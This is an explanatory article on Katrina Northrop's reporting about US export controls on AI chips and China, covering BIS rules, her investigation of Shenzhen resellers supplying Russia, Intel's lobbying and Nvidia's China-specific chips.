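# Katrina Northrop's reporting on AI chip supply and US export controls on China

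## Northrop's work and the export rules she reports on

Katrina Northrop is an American journalist who covers China, and much of her work is about Chinese companies' dealings with the rest of the world. She was a staff writer at The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, until August 2024, when she joined The Washington Post, according to The Wire China's staff page *Katrina Northrop*. The Wall Street Journal hired her in June 2026, again to cover China, according to Roush's *WSJ hires Northrop to cover China* (2026). In 2023 the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA) gave her its Award for Young Journalists for her investigative work on China's economic influence.

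Northrop wrote two articles about semiconductors for The Wire China. "The Chip Champion", her April 2022 cover story, is about Intel, the American chipmaker, which had fallen behind in advanced manufacturing and was trying to persuade Washington that its strength was also the country's. "The Sanctions Sieve" (2023) uses customs and company records to show that sister companies of two blacklisted Shenzhen chip traders were still shipping to Russia. Her colleagues wrote three other long pieces on chip controls for the magazine: "The AI Lockout", "Chasing the Chip Smugglers" and "Walling Off China", a 2025 history of the policy by Noah Berman and Eliot Chen.

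Northrop reports on US export controls, which forbid sending listed goods to certain countries, buyers or uses without a government license. Controls on advanced AI chips and the tools that make them are known as compute controls.

### Chips, licenses and lists

Training or running a large AI model mostly means multiplying very large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit the job because they carry out thousands of multiplications at once, and Nvidia designs most of the GPUs that AI developers buy. Each of these GPUs needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it running. Fast links join thousands of GPUs into one machine.

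Very few companies can make these parts. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates Nvidia's processors, and it depends on machines from a few suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials in the United States. The controls take advantage of there being so few suppliers. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the controls as a sequence in which the United States first cut off the chips, then the software and machinery for designing and making chips, and then the components China would need to build such machinery itself.

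The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Its basic tool is the license requirement, which obliges an exporter to apply to BIS for permission before shipping a listed item. How close this comes to a ban depends on how BIS treats the applications. Under a "presumption of denial," BIS almost always refuses, while under case-by-case review it may approve. The government can therefore allow or stop sales of a chip just by changing how it handles applications, as it did with two Nvidia products in 2025 and 2026.

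Export rules can require a license based on the product or the buyer. A product rule might cover every chip above a certain speed that is going to China, whoever ordered it. Buyer rules apply to named organizations, and the main one is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Nobody may export US goods to them without a special license.

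A chipmaker can get around the limit by designing a product that falls just under it, and a listed buyer can get around the Entity List by reorganizing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, so Honor could go back to licensing technology from American firms. Northrop explained this weakness in The Wire China in 2023, writing that an Entity List entry then applied only to the firm it named. The US Treasury's SDN list, which is used to cut people and firms off from the American financial system, also reached any company in which a listed person held at least half.

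The controls try to prevent diversion, the movement of a controlled product to a buyer or country that cannot legally receive it. Diversion often happens through resellers, which buy chips from makers, distributors or other traders and sell them on.

US export controls can also apply to chips that never enter the United States. Berman and Chen recount in The Wire China that when the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, suppliers argued that goods shipped from elsewhere were not US exports. The administration responded in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made anywhere if their production relied on American technology or equipment. Almost all advanced chips meet that description. The later controls could not have applied to TSMC without this rule.

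The 2022 controls were officially meant to keep the Chinese government from using advanced chips for weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and surveillance (Kannan and Rizvi, *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls*, 2022). The main objection, which Nvidia has pressed hardest, is that the controls reduce American companies' sales and push China to build its own chip industry.

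### The rules since August 2022

The first compute control was a private notice in August 2022, when Biden administration officials told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. This halted sales of the A100. According to Berman and Chen, Nvidia was then preparing full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get it. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* reports that the restriction became public on September 1 and also covered Nvidia's rival AMD.

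The general rules followed on October 7, 2022. They added advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to the government's list of controlled goods, with a presumption that export licenses for China would be denied. They also applied the foreign direct product rule so that suppliers in other countries could not sell China the same goods instead. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the most important foreign equipment makers, had not yet agreed to join, but did so by the end of January 2023.

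The 2022 rules controlled a chip only if it was fast at calculation and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia reduced its chips' link speed to 400 gigabytes a second and kept selling them to China. In October 2023, BIS ended this workaround by dropping the link-speed test and relying on two other measures.

One is total processing performance, which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, just above the main limit of 4,800. The H100 scores nearly 16,000. The other measure, performance density, divides the score by the area of the chip. BIS included it because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips, each under the limit, to match a large one. BIS also set a lower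 band, starting at 2,400 for most chips, to catch weaker products.

Government officials disagreed about where to draw these lines. Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell something "basically equivalent" to its slowed-down A100, one person told The Wire China, and the White House and three other agencies refused. The October 2023 package also required licenses for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. That provision took effect in November and later became very important. Rhodium Group's *All In* judged the package more ambitious than the original rules in what it tried to deny China.

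In December 2024, BIS restricted the sale of high-bandwidth memory to any buyer in China. According to the Congressional Research Service, some experts see this memory as a key chokepoint for China's ability to produce advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors. At the same time, BIS added 140 Chinese and China-linked organizations to the Entity List and extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, with exemptions for countries that had matching controls.

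The Biden administration's last large export control, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, hardly took effect. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy advanced chips freely, most other countries needed licenses and faced caps on total computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it over the next eighteen months.

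In April 2025 the new administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China. The H20 is from the same Hopper generation as the H100, but Nvidia had reduced its performance score to about 2,370, just under the lower band in the 2023 rules. That summer the government reversed itself and approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds, though it kept the license requirement in place.

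Washington similarly imposed a license requirement on chip-design software in May 2025, after China had suspended exports of rare earths, and lifted it in July once Beijing agreed to resume some of those shipments. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that the United States had always denied using export controls for economic leverage.

In December 2025, President Trump made a larger concession, saying Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 is the strongest Hopper chip. It calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, and its score is more than three times the 2023 limit. In January 2026, a BIS rule put the decision into effect by moving chips of that class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions such as a cap on the volume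 going to China. The newer, faster Blackwell generation stayed off limits.

The government opened a gap in its export controls when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Some sellers and buyers took this to mean that a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia could buy advanced chips without a license. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that the license requirement had applied since November 2023 and still did, as Tolomia reported in *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026). Nobody has a firm count of the chips that went through before the guidance. The figure of "hundreds of thousands" comes from one unnamed person in the supply chain who spoke to Reuters. The guidance let data centers keep running the chips they already had. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out that it also did not require foundries such as TSMC to check closely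 whether a customer was a Chinese shell company.

The controls on physical shipments did not cover rental, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still use one over the internet in a data center abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on such remote access in mid-November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for a regulator's press release. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected diversion, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

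The rule took effect on November 19, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains its terms. Anyone shipping advanced chips to a data center, anywhere in the world, now needs a license if they know the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing power counts as significant if its combined score is above 12 million, roughly 760 H100s. Data centers linked into a single system count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting the work across several sites. Centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

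The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Qualifying American-owned buyers there are exempt. The rule also gives foundries fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls, which is relevant to McGuire's complaint, and it finally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027 and may still change the terms.

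Congress is trying to write some of these controls into law, which would make them harder for a president to trade away. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access. Three other measures would let Congress review licenses for advanced AI chips, have the Commerce Department track where chips end up, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. A push to attach three export-control measures to the annual defense bill was already under way in July, when Beijing called it a threat to global supply chains, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

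Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled his support for the chip bills on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last the sponsors needed, Faisal wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. For now, BIS still decides case by case on sales of the H200, which is a generation older.

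## Customs and company records: chips resold to Russia

"The Sanctions Sieve", Northrop's cover story of April 2, 2023, follows ordinary chips rather than AI chips from China to Russia. It matters for AI chip controls because they also rely on a blacklist of named firms, and Northrop had records of who kept selling after a firm was blacklisted.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States restricted the sale of essentially all American semiconductors to Russia. Its rules for China were much looser. They restricted leading-edge chips, but the parts in Northrop's story were basic, many of them suitable for a microwave oven or a laptop charger, and a trader in Shenzhen could normally buy them without a license. Weapons makers use the same parts. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, analyzed 27 Russian weapon systems and found that US export controls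 covered only 18 percent of the components, The Wire China reported. Since no product rule kept such chips out of Shenzhen, the US government had to target particular traders, which it did through the Entity List.

### Six companies in one high-rise

BIS had already listed two Shenzhen resellers, Winninc Electronics and AOOK Technology. It listed Winninc and five other companies in June 2022 for supporting Russia's military or defense industry (Federal Register, 2022), and added AOOK on similar grounds in February 2023 (Federal Register, *Additions of Entities to the Entity List*, 2023).

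Northrop looked for companies related to these two. She compared shareholder names in WireScreen, a database of Chinese company ownership, with Hong Kong corporate filings, and she checked office addresses and the permit numbers that the Chinese state issues to websites. Three people, Huang Jun, Yang Kai and Yang Fang, appeared repeatedly as shareholders of six companies, all operating from the same high-rise in Shenzhen. She matched the companies with Russian customs records from Import Genius, a trade-data firm. The table shows The Wire China's findings.

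| Company | Recorded owner | On the Entity List on April 2, 2023 | Appears to export to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winninc Electronics | Huang Jun (sole shareholder) | Yes | Yes |
| Wynn Electronics | Huang Jun (sole shareholder) | No | Yes |
| Shenzhen Wynn Electronics | Yang Kai (99 percent) | No | Yes |
| Kelly Electronic Components | Yang Kai (100 percent) | No | No |
| AOOK Technology | Yang Fang | Yes | Yes |
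| WinQ Electronics | Yang Fang | No | Yes |

Company records list the same owner for Winninc and Wynn Electronics, and Winninc once used the name Wynn Electronics. A shared website permit number ties AOOK to Shenzhen Wynn. The evidence connecting Huang Jun's companies to those of the two Yangs is weaker. It consists of a shared building, near-identical names and sales copy, and a LinkedIn page that describes Yang Fang as manager of Wynn Electronics and a former employee of Winninc. Yang Fang, replying from an email address listed on Wynn Electronics' website, denied knowing any of the companies.

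The network exported at least $2.5 million of goods to Russia in 2022, including nearly $500,000 in November and December. Many of the parts came from Texas Instruments and Analog Devices in the United States or Infineon in Germany. Winninc did the most trade until BIS listed it. By November and December, Wynn Electronics, which BIS had not listed, had taken its place. If the customs entries refer to the mainland company in the table, the business had passed from one of Huang Jun's companies to another. Yang Fang set up WinQ in Hong Kong a month after Winninc was listed.

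The customs data show no sign that the Winninc listing reduced the network's sales. The $2.5 million total averages about $210,000 a month, and sales in November and December were slightly under $250,000 a month. But two months is a short period, and the data stop at the end of 2022, before BIS listed AOOK, so they can't show whether that second listing had an effect.

Northrop could not establish what the chips were for. Most of Wynn Electronics' shipments in those two months went to PERCo, a maker of security equipment in Saint Petersburg. PERCo had taken part in exhibitions linked to the Russian military, but that does not show it put these parts into weapons. Other customers included telecom companies and electronics wholesalers, which would have resold the parts.

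Fifteen days after the article appeared, BIS published the listing of a Chinese company, Wynn Electronics Co. Ltd. The Federal Register's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) places it among 16 entities that had tried to evade export controls and to acquire American goods for Russia's military or defense industry. The main unlisted exporter in Northrop's article has the same name, but this is weak proof that they are the same company, because several companies in the network have Wynn in their names. There is also no evidence that the article prompted the listing.

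### Would a rule on subsidiaries have reached the sister firms?

In 2023, an Entity List entry covered only the firm it named, so a supplier could sell ordinary chips to Wynn Electronics without a special license unless Wynn was acting as a front for Winninc. BIS guidance encouraged suppliers to check for that.

BIS changed this in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed entities. According to the Federal Register (2025), BIS was concerned that listed firms could evade the restrictions by creating new companies, and that it was spending too much effort adding those companies to the list one at a time. The rule combines the holdings of listed owners, so if one listed company owns 35 percent of a firm and another owns 15 percent, the restrictions apply to that firm and to any company it owns at least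 half of. The Wire China reported in October 2025 that the change had extended the restrictions to more than 20,000 additional companies.

The affiliates rule would not have covered any of the four unlisted companies in the network Northrop described, because it applies to subsidiaries of listed companies and these four belong to individuals whom BIS had not listed. Huang Jun owns all of Wynn Electronics and all of Winninc, the listed company, but Winninc owns no part of Wynn Electronics. Yang Kai owns Shenzhen Wynn and Kelly, and Yang Fang owns WinQ.

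The Affiliates Rule would still have made the sister firms harder to supply. It treats shared directors and other signs of common control as a "red flag" that a seller must investigate before shipping. Winninc's only director owned Wynn Electronics outright. Law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* confirms that the rule does not cover a company through control without half ownership, although dealing with a known front for a listed firm remains illegal.

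BIS borrowed its 50 percent test from the Treasury's SDN list. Northrop's article presents that list as a better tool against such a network, but its effect depends on whom the Treasury names. Listing only Winninc and AOOK would not block any other company in the table, because neither owns one. Listing Huang Jun would block Winninc and Wynn Electronics, listing Yang Kai would block Shenzhen Wynn and Kelly, and listing Yang Fang would block AOOK and WinQ. Listing all three people would block all six firms and any new company in which they held half or more. The affiliates rule also covers companies at least half owned by people on the SDN list under certain sanctions programs, so these listings could trigger BIS's restrictions.

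Owners can respond by transferring their shares to someone else. In guidance of March 31, 2026, the Treasury told companies to look past the paperwork to who really benefits and makes the decisions. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* explains that the guidance treats transfers to relatives or close associates, and transfers close to the date of a listing, as warning signs. The Treasury had already enforced this view in June 2025, when it announced a penalty of almost $216 million against GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm that had managed money for a sanctioned Russian oligarch. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing company fell outside the 50 percent rule, but its managers knew whose money it was.

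BIS can also put an address on the Entity List, which would fit the Shenzhen network. The listing would cover sister firms at that address regardless of who owned them, but it would also cover unrelated tenants of the building, and the traders could move.

The affiliates rule is not in force as of December 2026. BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, after six weeks, as part of a trade deal between the United States and China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). Under the suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025), the rule was to return automatically a year later. Days before that date, BIS postponed its return until January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the postponement to the continuing truce. For now,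 as in 2023, even a wholly owned subsidiary of a listed company is outside the Entity List unless BIS names it.

### Disagreements over enforcement

The experts Northrop interviewed for The Wire China disagreed about how much a better list could achieve. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official at CSIS, distinguished between established companies, which have a lot to lose from a listing, and companies that exist to evade controls. Chasing the second kind is a game of "whack-a-mole", because they can close and reopen under a new name with the same employees.

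The Winninc-AOOK network fits his description only in part. Winninc dates from 2011, and Wynn Electronics was advertising its new Russian staff in 2016 and had a booth at a Moscow chip fair the following year. These traders had an established Russian business, and only WinQ looks like a company created as a replacement. Matthew Klein, an economics writer who tracks trade with Russia, thought such firms should be easy to deter, since their American, European and Asian customers are worth far more to them than Russia. Deterring them would require a real threat to that other business. As long as the network had unlisted companies to trade through, it could serve Russia as well as its other customers. One of its firms was advertising for a "Foreign Trade Director" in March 2023.

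Another dispute was over the chipmakers' responsibility. Texas Instruments told Northrop that it had stopped selling to Russia at the end of February 2022, and the trade data showed no direct shipments from the United States to the network. The chips had probably passed through several resellers or come from factories abroad. Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official, argued that a manufacturer must have a system for spotting suspicious customers but is not legally to blame for what happens "three layers down", any more than Ford is liable when a driver speeds. Ryan Fayhee, a sanctions lawyer, set a higher standard for compliance. He said that when he traces back the path of a product that has reached Russia, he can almost always find a warning that someone should have followed up.

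Wolf was describing legal liability and Fayhee good practice, so their positions are compatible. In March 2023 the Commerce and Treasury departments told companies to watch for addresses shared by several closely held firms, and the Shenzhen high-rise was such an address. But the distributor that dealt directly with the network was best placed to notice, and it may have been a Chinese company with little to fear from US authorities.

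Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official at the Center for a New American Security, suggested that the government consider a harsher tool if the existing one was not changing behavior. She noted that Washington had eventually turned to SDN listings against Iran, and asked whether the US had reached that point with China. Wolf compared these listings to antibiotics, which become less effective when overused. He worried that Chinese companies would gradually move their business out of the American financial system, and that threatening to exclude them would then have little effect.

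Ivan Kanapathy, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, doubted that Washington could do much alone, because export controls usually need the cooperation of the destination's government. The Carnegie Endowment's *Hong Kong’s Technology Lifeline to Russia* (2023) provides good evidence for this by comparing three trading hubs. Singapore joined the sanctions, and its chip exports to Russia fell to almost nothing in 2022. The United Arab Emirates did not join, and its exports rose from $1.6 million to $24.3 million. Hong Kong, whose leader said the city had no duty to enforce other countries' sanctions, doubled its exports to about $400 million.

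Wolf's solution was better enforcement, but in 2023 BIS had only about 550 staff to monitor companies worldwide. By then, the United States had listed around 150 Chinese companies since President Biden took office and about 450 Russian and Belarusian entities since the invasion. A CSIS report proposed giving BIS another $44 million a year, a 23 percent increase, to hire analysts and buy modern data tools to replace the "Google searches and Microsoft Excel" they typically used.

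Northrop's investigation supports the point about tools, since she traced the network using the kind of ownership and trade databases that a better-funded BIS could buy. Acting faster would be harder for BIS because it has to build a case against each firm. WinQ appeared within about a month of Winninc's listing, while AOOK was listed eight months after Winninc. The affiliates rule offered a cheaper solution by moving much of the work to exporters, who would have had to establish their customers' ownership and could have faced penalties even for an innocent mistake.

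### How large was the trade?

The Winninc-AOOK network was a tiny part of the trade. Ten days after Northrop's article, Nikkei Asia published an investigation of 2022 Russian customs data, summarized in Re: Russia's *The One-Sided Fence* (2023). The investigation found more than $740 million in shipments of American-brand chips. Of that, $570 million came through mainland China and Hong Kong, up from $51 million in 2021. The $2.5 million Northrop reported for the network is less than half a percent of the $570 million.

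This gives only the order of magnitude, because the two figures measure different things. Nikkei counted deals of at least $100,000 in American brands. Northrop counted everything her six companies sent directly to Russia, including European parts and presumably many smaller shipments. She left out goods that went through Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, so the network's real sales may have been higher. National totals also depend on what is counted. The Carnegie Endowment cites an estimate, not limited to American brands or large deals, of over $500 million in chips from mainland China in 2022, on top of Hong Kong's $400 million.

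Nikkei also found a much larger example of what Allen described. Agu Information Technology registered in Hong Kong in April 2022, using the address of a residential building. In the second half of that year, it sold $18.74 million worth of chips to Mistral, a Russian firm that had shown no activity before the war. That was more than seven times what the whole network in Northrop's reporting sold in a year.

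Later research found that the trade continued. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) examines four categories of integrated circuits that the United States and its allies consider most important for Russian precision weapons. In Russian customs data, imports of these chips reached almost $300 million in December 2022, settled at around $200 million a month in the first half of 2023, and were back near $300 million that December. Monthly imports had usually been between $50 million and $150 million in early 2020 and 2021. By August 2024 the Treasury had sanctioned most of the biggest suppliers, but new trading companies kept appearing in Russia, China and Hong Kong soon after each round of sanctions.

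Figures that exporting countries report to the United Nations show the opposite, with shipments in 2022 and 2023 at between a third and a half of their prewar level. One possible reason is that goods sold through intermediaries may never be recorded as exports to Russia. The Russian records can also mislead. Some versions show imports from Hong Kong collapsing in March 2023 and places such as Malaysia and Taiwan taking over, but Kossek and Stewart found that Hong Kong suppliers were still behind almost all of those shipments.

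In February 2026 ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reported on a study by the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, an advocacy group. The study identified seven traders in Hong Kong and mainland China that had supplied Russian importers with European technology without being sanctioned. One of them, Woeroon Electronic Sourcing, and its sister company in Shenzhen played a key part in transfers worth nearly $28 million between 2022 and 2024. The researchers recommended that governments target the people who run these businesses and stop them from forming new companies. The ownership of the Winninc-AOOK network supports the same recommendation.

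The controls did make chips more expensive for Russia. Kossek and Stewart found that the value of its imports in the four categories had risen since the invasion while their total weight had fallen slightly, so Russia was paying more per kilogram. Some of that increase may reflect better chips, since Nikkei found that Russia bought more expensive models in 2022 than in 2021, including Intel chips at over $10,000 each. Russia also had to spend state resources on procurement networks in third countries, including one in Estonia that the FSB, Russia's security service, apparently ran.

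## Company reporting: how chipmakers responded to the rules

The Shenzhen traders in "The Sanctions Sieve" got around the Entity List by selling through sister companies. A large chipmaker can redesign its products to fit the rules, or lobby the government to change its policy. Northrop's cover story of April 24, 2022, "The Chip Champion?", is about Intel, which was lobbying the government.

### Intel asks for help

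The US government wanted to lock China out of the advanced chip supply chain and bring more of that manufacturing back to the United States, according to The Wire China. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel mass-produce advanced logic chips, the kind that do a computer's calculations. Nvidia designs its chips but has no factories. Intel was therefore the only American company that could plausibly do what the government wanted.

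Northrop's article begins at President Biden's State of the Union address in March 2022, where one of the guests was Patrick Gelsinger, chief executive of Intel, a company with $79 billion in annual revenue. Fox Business' *Jill Biden SOTU guest is CEO of company with deep ties* pointed out that Intel had sponsored the Beijing Olympics. Intel had also apologized, after an outcry in Chinese state media, for discouraging its suppliers from doing business with the Xinjiang region.

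Intel once led the world in chip manufacturing. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cites a Financial Times article that traces Intel's decline to a decision, nearly a decade earlier, to ignore a new chipmaking technology. Intel was still far behind in April 2024, two years after Northrop's story, when it ranked last of the three manufacturers and made none of the most advanced chips, according to American Affairs' *How Intel’s Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*.

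Gelsinger wanted subsidies, and in 2021 he told The Economic Club of Washington, D.C. that the US share of chip manufacturing had fallen to 12 percent and that running his factories in Asia would be 30 to 50 percent cheaper because governments there had paid to attract the industry. He also wanted Washington to favor American companies over TSMC and Samsung, arguing that money given to foreign firms pays for research and patents that end up abroad. TechPowerUp (2021) replied that this was not entirely true of contract chipmakers. Taipei Times (2024) reported that in January 2022 Gelsinger stood beside Biden to announce a $20 billion investment in two Ohio factories, which he said might eventually grow to $100 billion.

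In August 2025 the Trump administration planned to convert more than $10 billion in grants into a 10 percent stake in Intel. Albergotti (2025) called this a partial and temporary fix in *The US needs a chips game changer. Intel isn't that*. By July 2026 the Wall Street Journal had run a headline, listed by CSET, saying that the White House's effort to fix Intel was working.

Northrop has since worked for The Washington Post and the Journal, but her two Wire China stories are the only chip articles confirmed as hers. The evidence on Nvidia, the company most affected by the compute controls, comes from other reporters and Nvidia.

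### Nvidia's chips for China

Chen (2023) reported in *The AI Lockout* that Nvidia made more than a fifth of its 2022 revenue in China, and that a Taiwanese brokerage estimated 95 percent of the country's large data centers ran on Nvidia chips. Part of the attraction was CUDA, the software platform for programming Nvidia's GPUs. Moving code written in CUDA to another company's chips takes a lot of work.

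To keep these customers, Nvidia repeatedly designed chips that fell just within the US limits. The H200 is the exception, since Nvidia did not weaken it and the US government changed its policy to allow it.

| Chip | Based on | What Nvidia changed | US treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Links to other chips a third slower | Legal until the October 2023 rules |
| H800 | H100 | Slower links to other chips | Legal until the October 2023 rules |
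| H20 | Hopper generation | Performance score cut to about 2,370 | License required from April 2025; sales approved that summer for 15 percent of the proceeds |
| H200 | Hopper generation | Nothing | Sales to approved customers allowed from December 2025 for 25 percent of the revenue |

Nvidia could easily turn the A100 into the A800, because slower links alone made the chip legal to export. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Chen that the government had set its 2022 thresholds "exactly where the A100 sits." CSIS noted that a manufacturer could also understate the link speed, or sell a chip whose speed the buyer could adjust afterwards. Chinese companies acquired hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s, according to SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise*.

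Nvidia had to cut calculating speed far more for the H20. But the performance score does not include memory, and memory speed greatly affects how fast a chip can run a finished AI model. Hausenloy (2025), in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge*, argued that the H20 had kept key capabilities and would let China deploy AI at massive scale. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek was already using H20s, according to NPR's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown* (2025).

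### What the bans cost Nvidia

When the government stopped sales of the A100 in August 2022, Nvidia warned that it could lose $400 million in sales that quarter, and its share price fell 6 percent. Six months later the A800 was on the market. Chen reported that Nvidia's sales in China had fallen, but that revenue in the division that includes its AI business had grown 36 percent in a year, to $15 billion.

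The H20 ban was more expensive. In early April 2025, the administration appeared to have dropped its plan to restrict the chip after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. About a week later, Nvidia disclosed that it could no longer export the H20 to China and would take a $5.5 billion charge. Its shares fell almost 7 percent in after-hours trading (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*). KrASIA reported that the actual writedown was $4.5 billion and that Nvidia stood to lose a further $8 billion in H20 revenue the following quarter. Nvidia's data center revenue still rose 73 percent.

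A writedown covers goods and orders that have lost their value, while lost revenue is an estimate of what customers would have bought. Neither figure is the total cost of the controls to Nvidia, which also depends on whether it could use the same factory capacity for other chips or for customers in other countries.

Nvidia can face legal penalties for misstating its results to investors, so its filings are good evidence of past revenue and writedowns. Its forecasts are less reliable, as the $1 billion difference between the expected and actual H20 charge shows. Its risk warnings are weaker evidence still, because companies list many possible risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Sales figures also cannot show who ends up using the chips, because a reseller can move them across a border after Nvidia has recorded the sale.

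### Permission without sales

In July 2025 Huang announced that the government would let Nvidia sell the H20 again (Kurtenbach, 2025, *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*). The revenue-sharing deal that followed in August became a precedent for the H200 deal four months later, although analysts had told Fortune (2025) that it was a one-off product of trade talks with China.

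By then China's government had become an obstacle too. It was wary of American control over its supply of high-end GPUs and wanted assurance that the H20 posed no security risk, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. Nvidia told its suppliers to suspend work on the chip, The Information reported.

H200 sales in China also stalled. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports* put Chinese demand for the chip at $40 billion to $50 billion, but sales were still frozen in late February 2026, almost three months after Trump's announcement, according to the South China Morning Post. Nvidia reported record quarterly earnings but warned that the Chinese market remained uncertain.

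In November 2026, Nvidia said it would stop selling some data center chips from its Hopper generation to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia's sales to China were under heavier scrutiny after reports that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset.

Nvidia's board took direct charge of export compliance that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to know who at the company had been aware of possible compliance failures, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. BIS was still willing to consider H200 licenses case by case, so political pressure probably explains Nvidia's decision better than any change in the rules.

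### Do the bans help Chinese chipmakers?

Nvidia has argued since 2022 that export controls could strengthen its foreign rivals. It warned in its annual report that the new license requirements might "encourage customers in China to pursue alternatives to our products," including Chinese ones. Huang later appealed to the national interest, saying that the United States wins if DeepSeek runs on American chips. Intel had also equated its own strength with the country's, but it was seeking subsidies from Washington rather than permission to sell.

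Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes two ways to set the performance limit. Under "freeze in place," the United States keeps the same limit for years. The Trump administration argued that this would give Huawei the Chinese market as soon as its chips reached the limit. Under a "sliding scale," the United States would raise the limit as Chinese chips improved, so that Nvidia could always offer a competitive chip. The drawback is that China would get better American chips every time its own industry advanced.

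Chinese chipmakers have grown quickly under the controls. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a newsletter article hostile to the policy. Cambricon, a smaller AI chip designer, reported strong growth in the first quarter of 2026 and became the most expensive stock on mainland China's exchanges, according to the South China Morning Post. DeepSeek has chosen Huawei chips to train some of its models. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* attributes much of Huawei's rise to the controls, saying they protected it from foreign competition and gave Chinese customers a reason to buy from it.

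It is hard to say how much of this growth the controls caused. Demand for AI chips has risen sharply worldwide, and Beijing supports its chipmakers for other reasons too. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

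Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese companies still cannot make enough chips. Chris Miller, a chip industry historian, told NPR in April 2025 that the H20 was better than many, perhaps most, Chinese chips, and that China was "critically reliant" on imports from Nvidia because its own production was too small. A report cited in CNAS's *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026) estimated that, with H200s allowed, China could buy twice as much AI computing power as it could produce at home. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that Huawei's position is evidence that the controls are working.

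TechInsights' estimate of Chinese demand for the H200 alone is at least three times the AI chip revenue Huawei expects in 2026. The comparison is rough, because a dollar spent on a Huawei chip may buy a different amount of computing power than a dollar spent on an H200.

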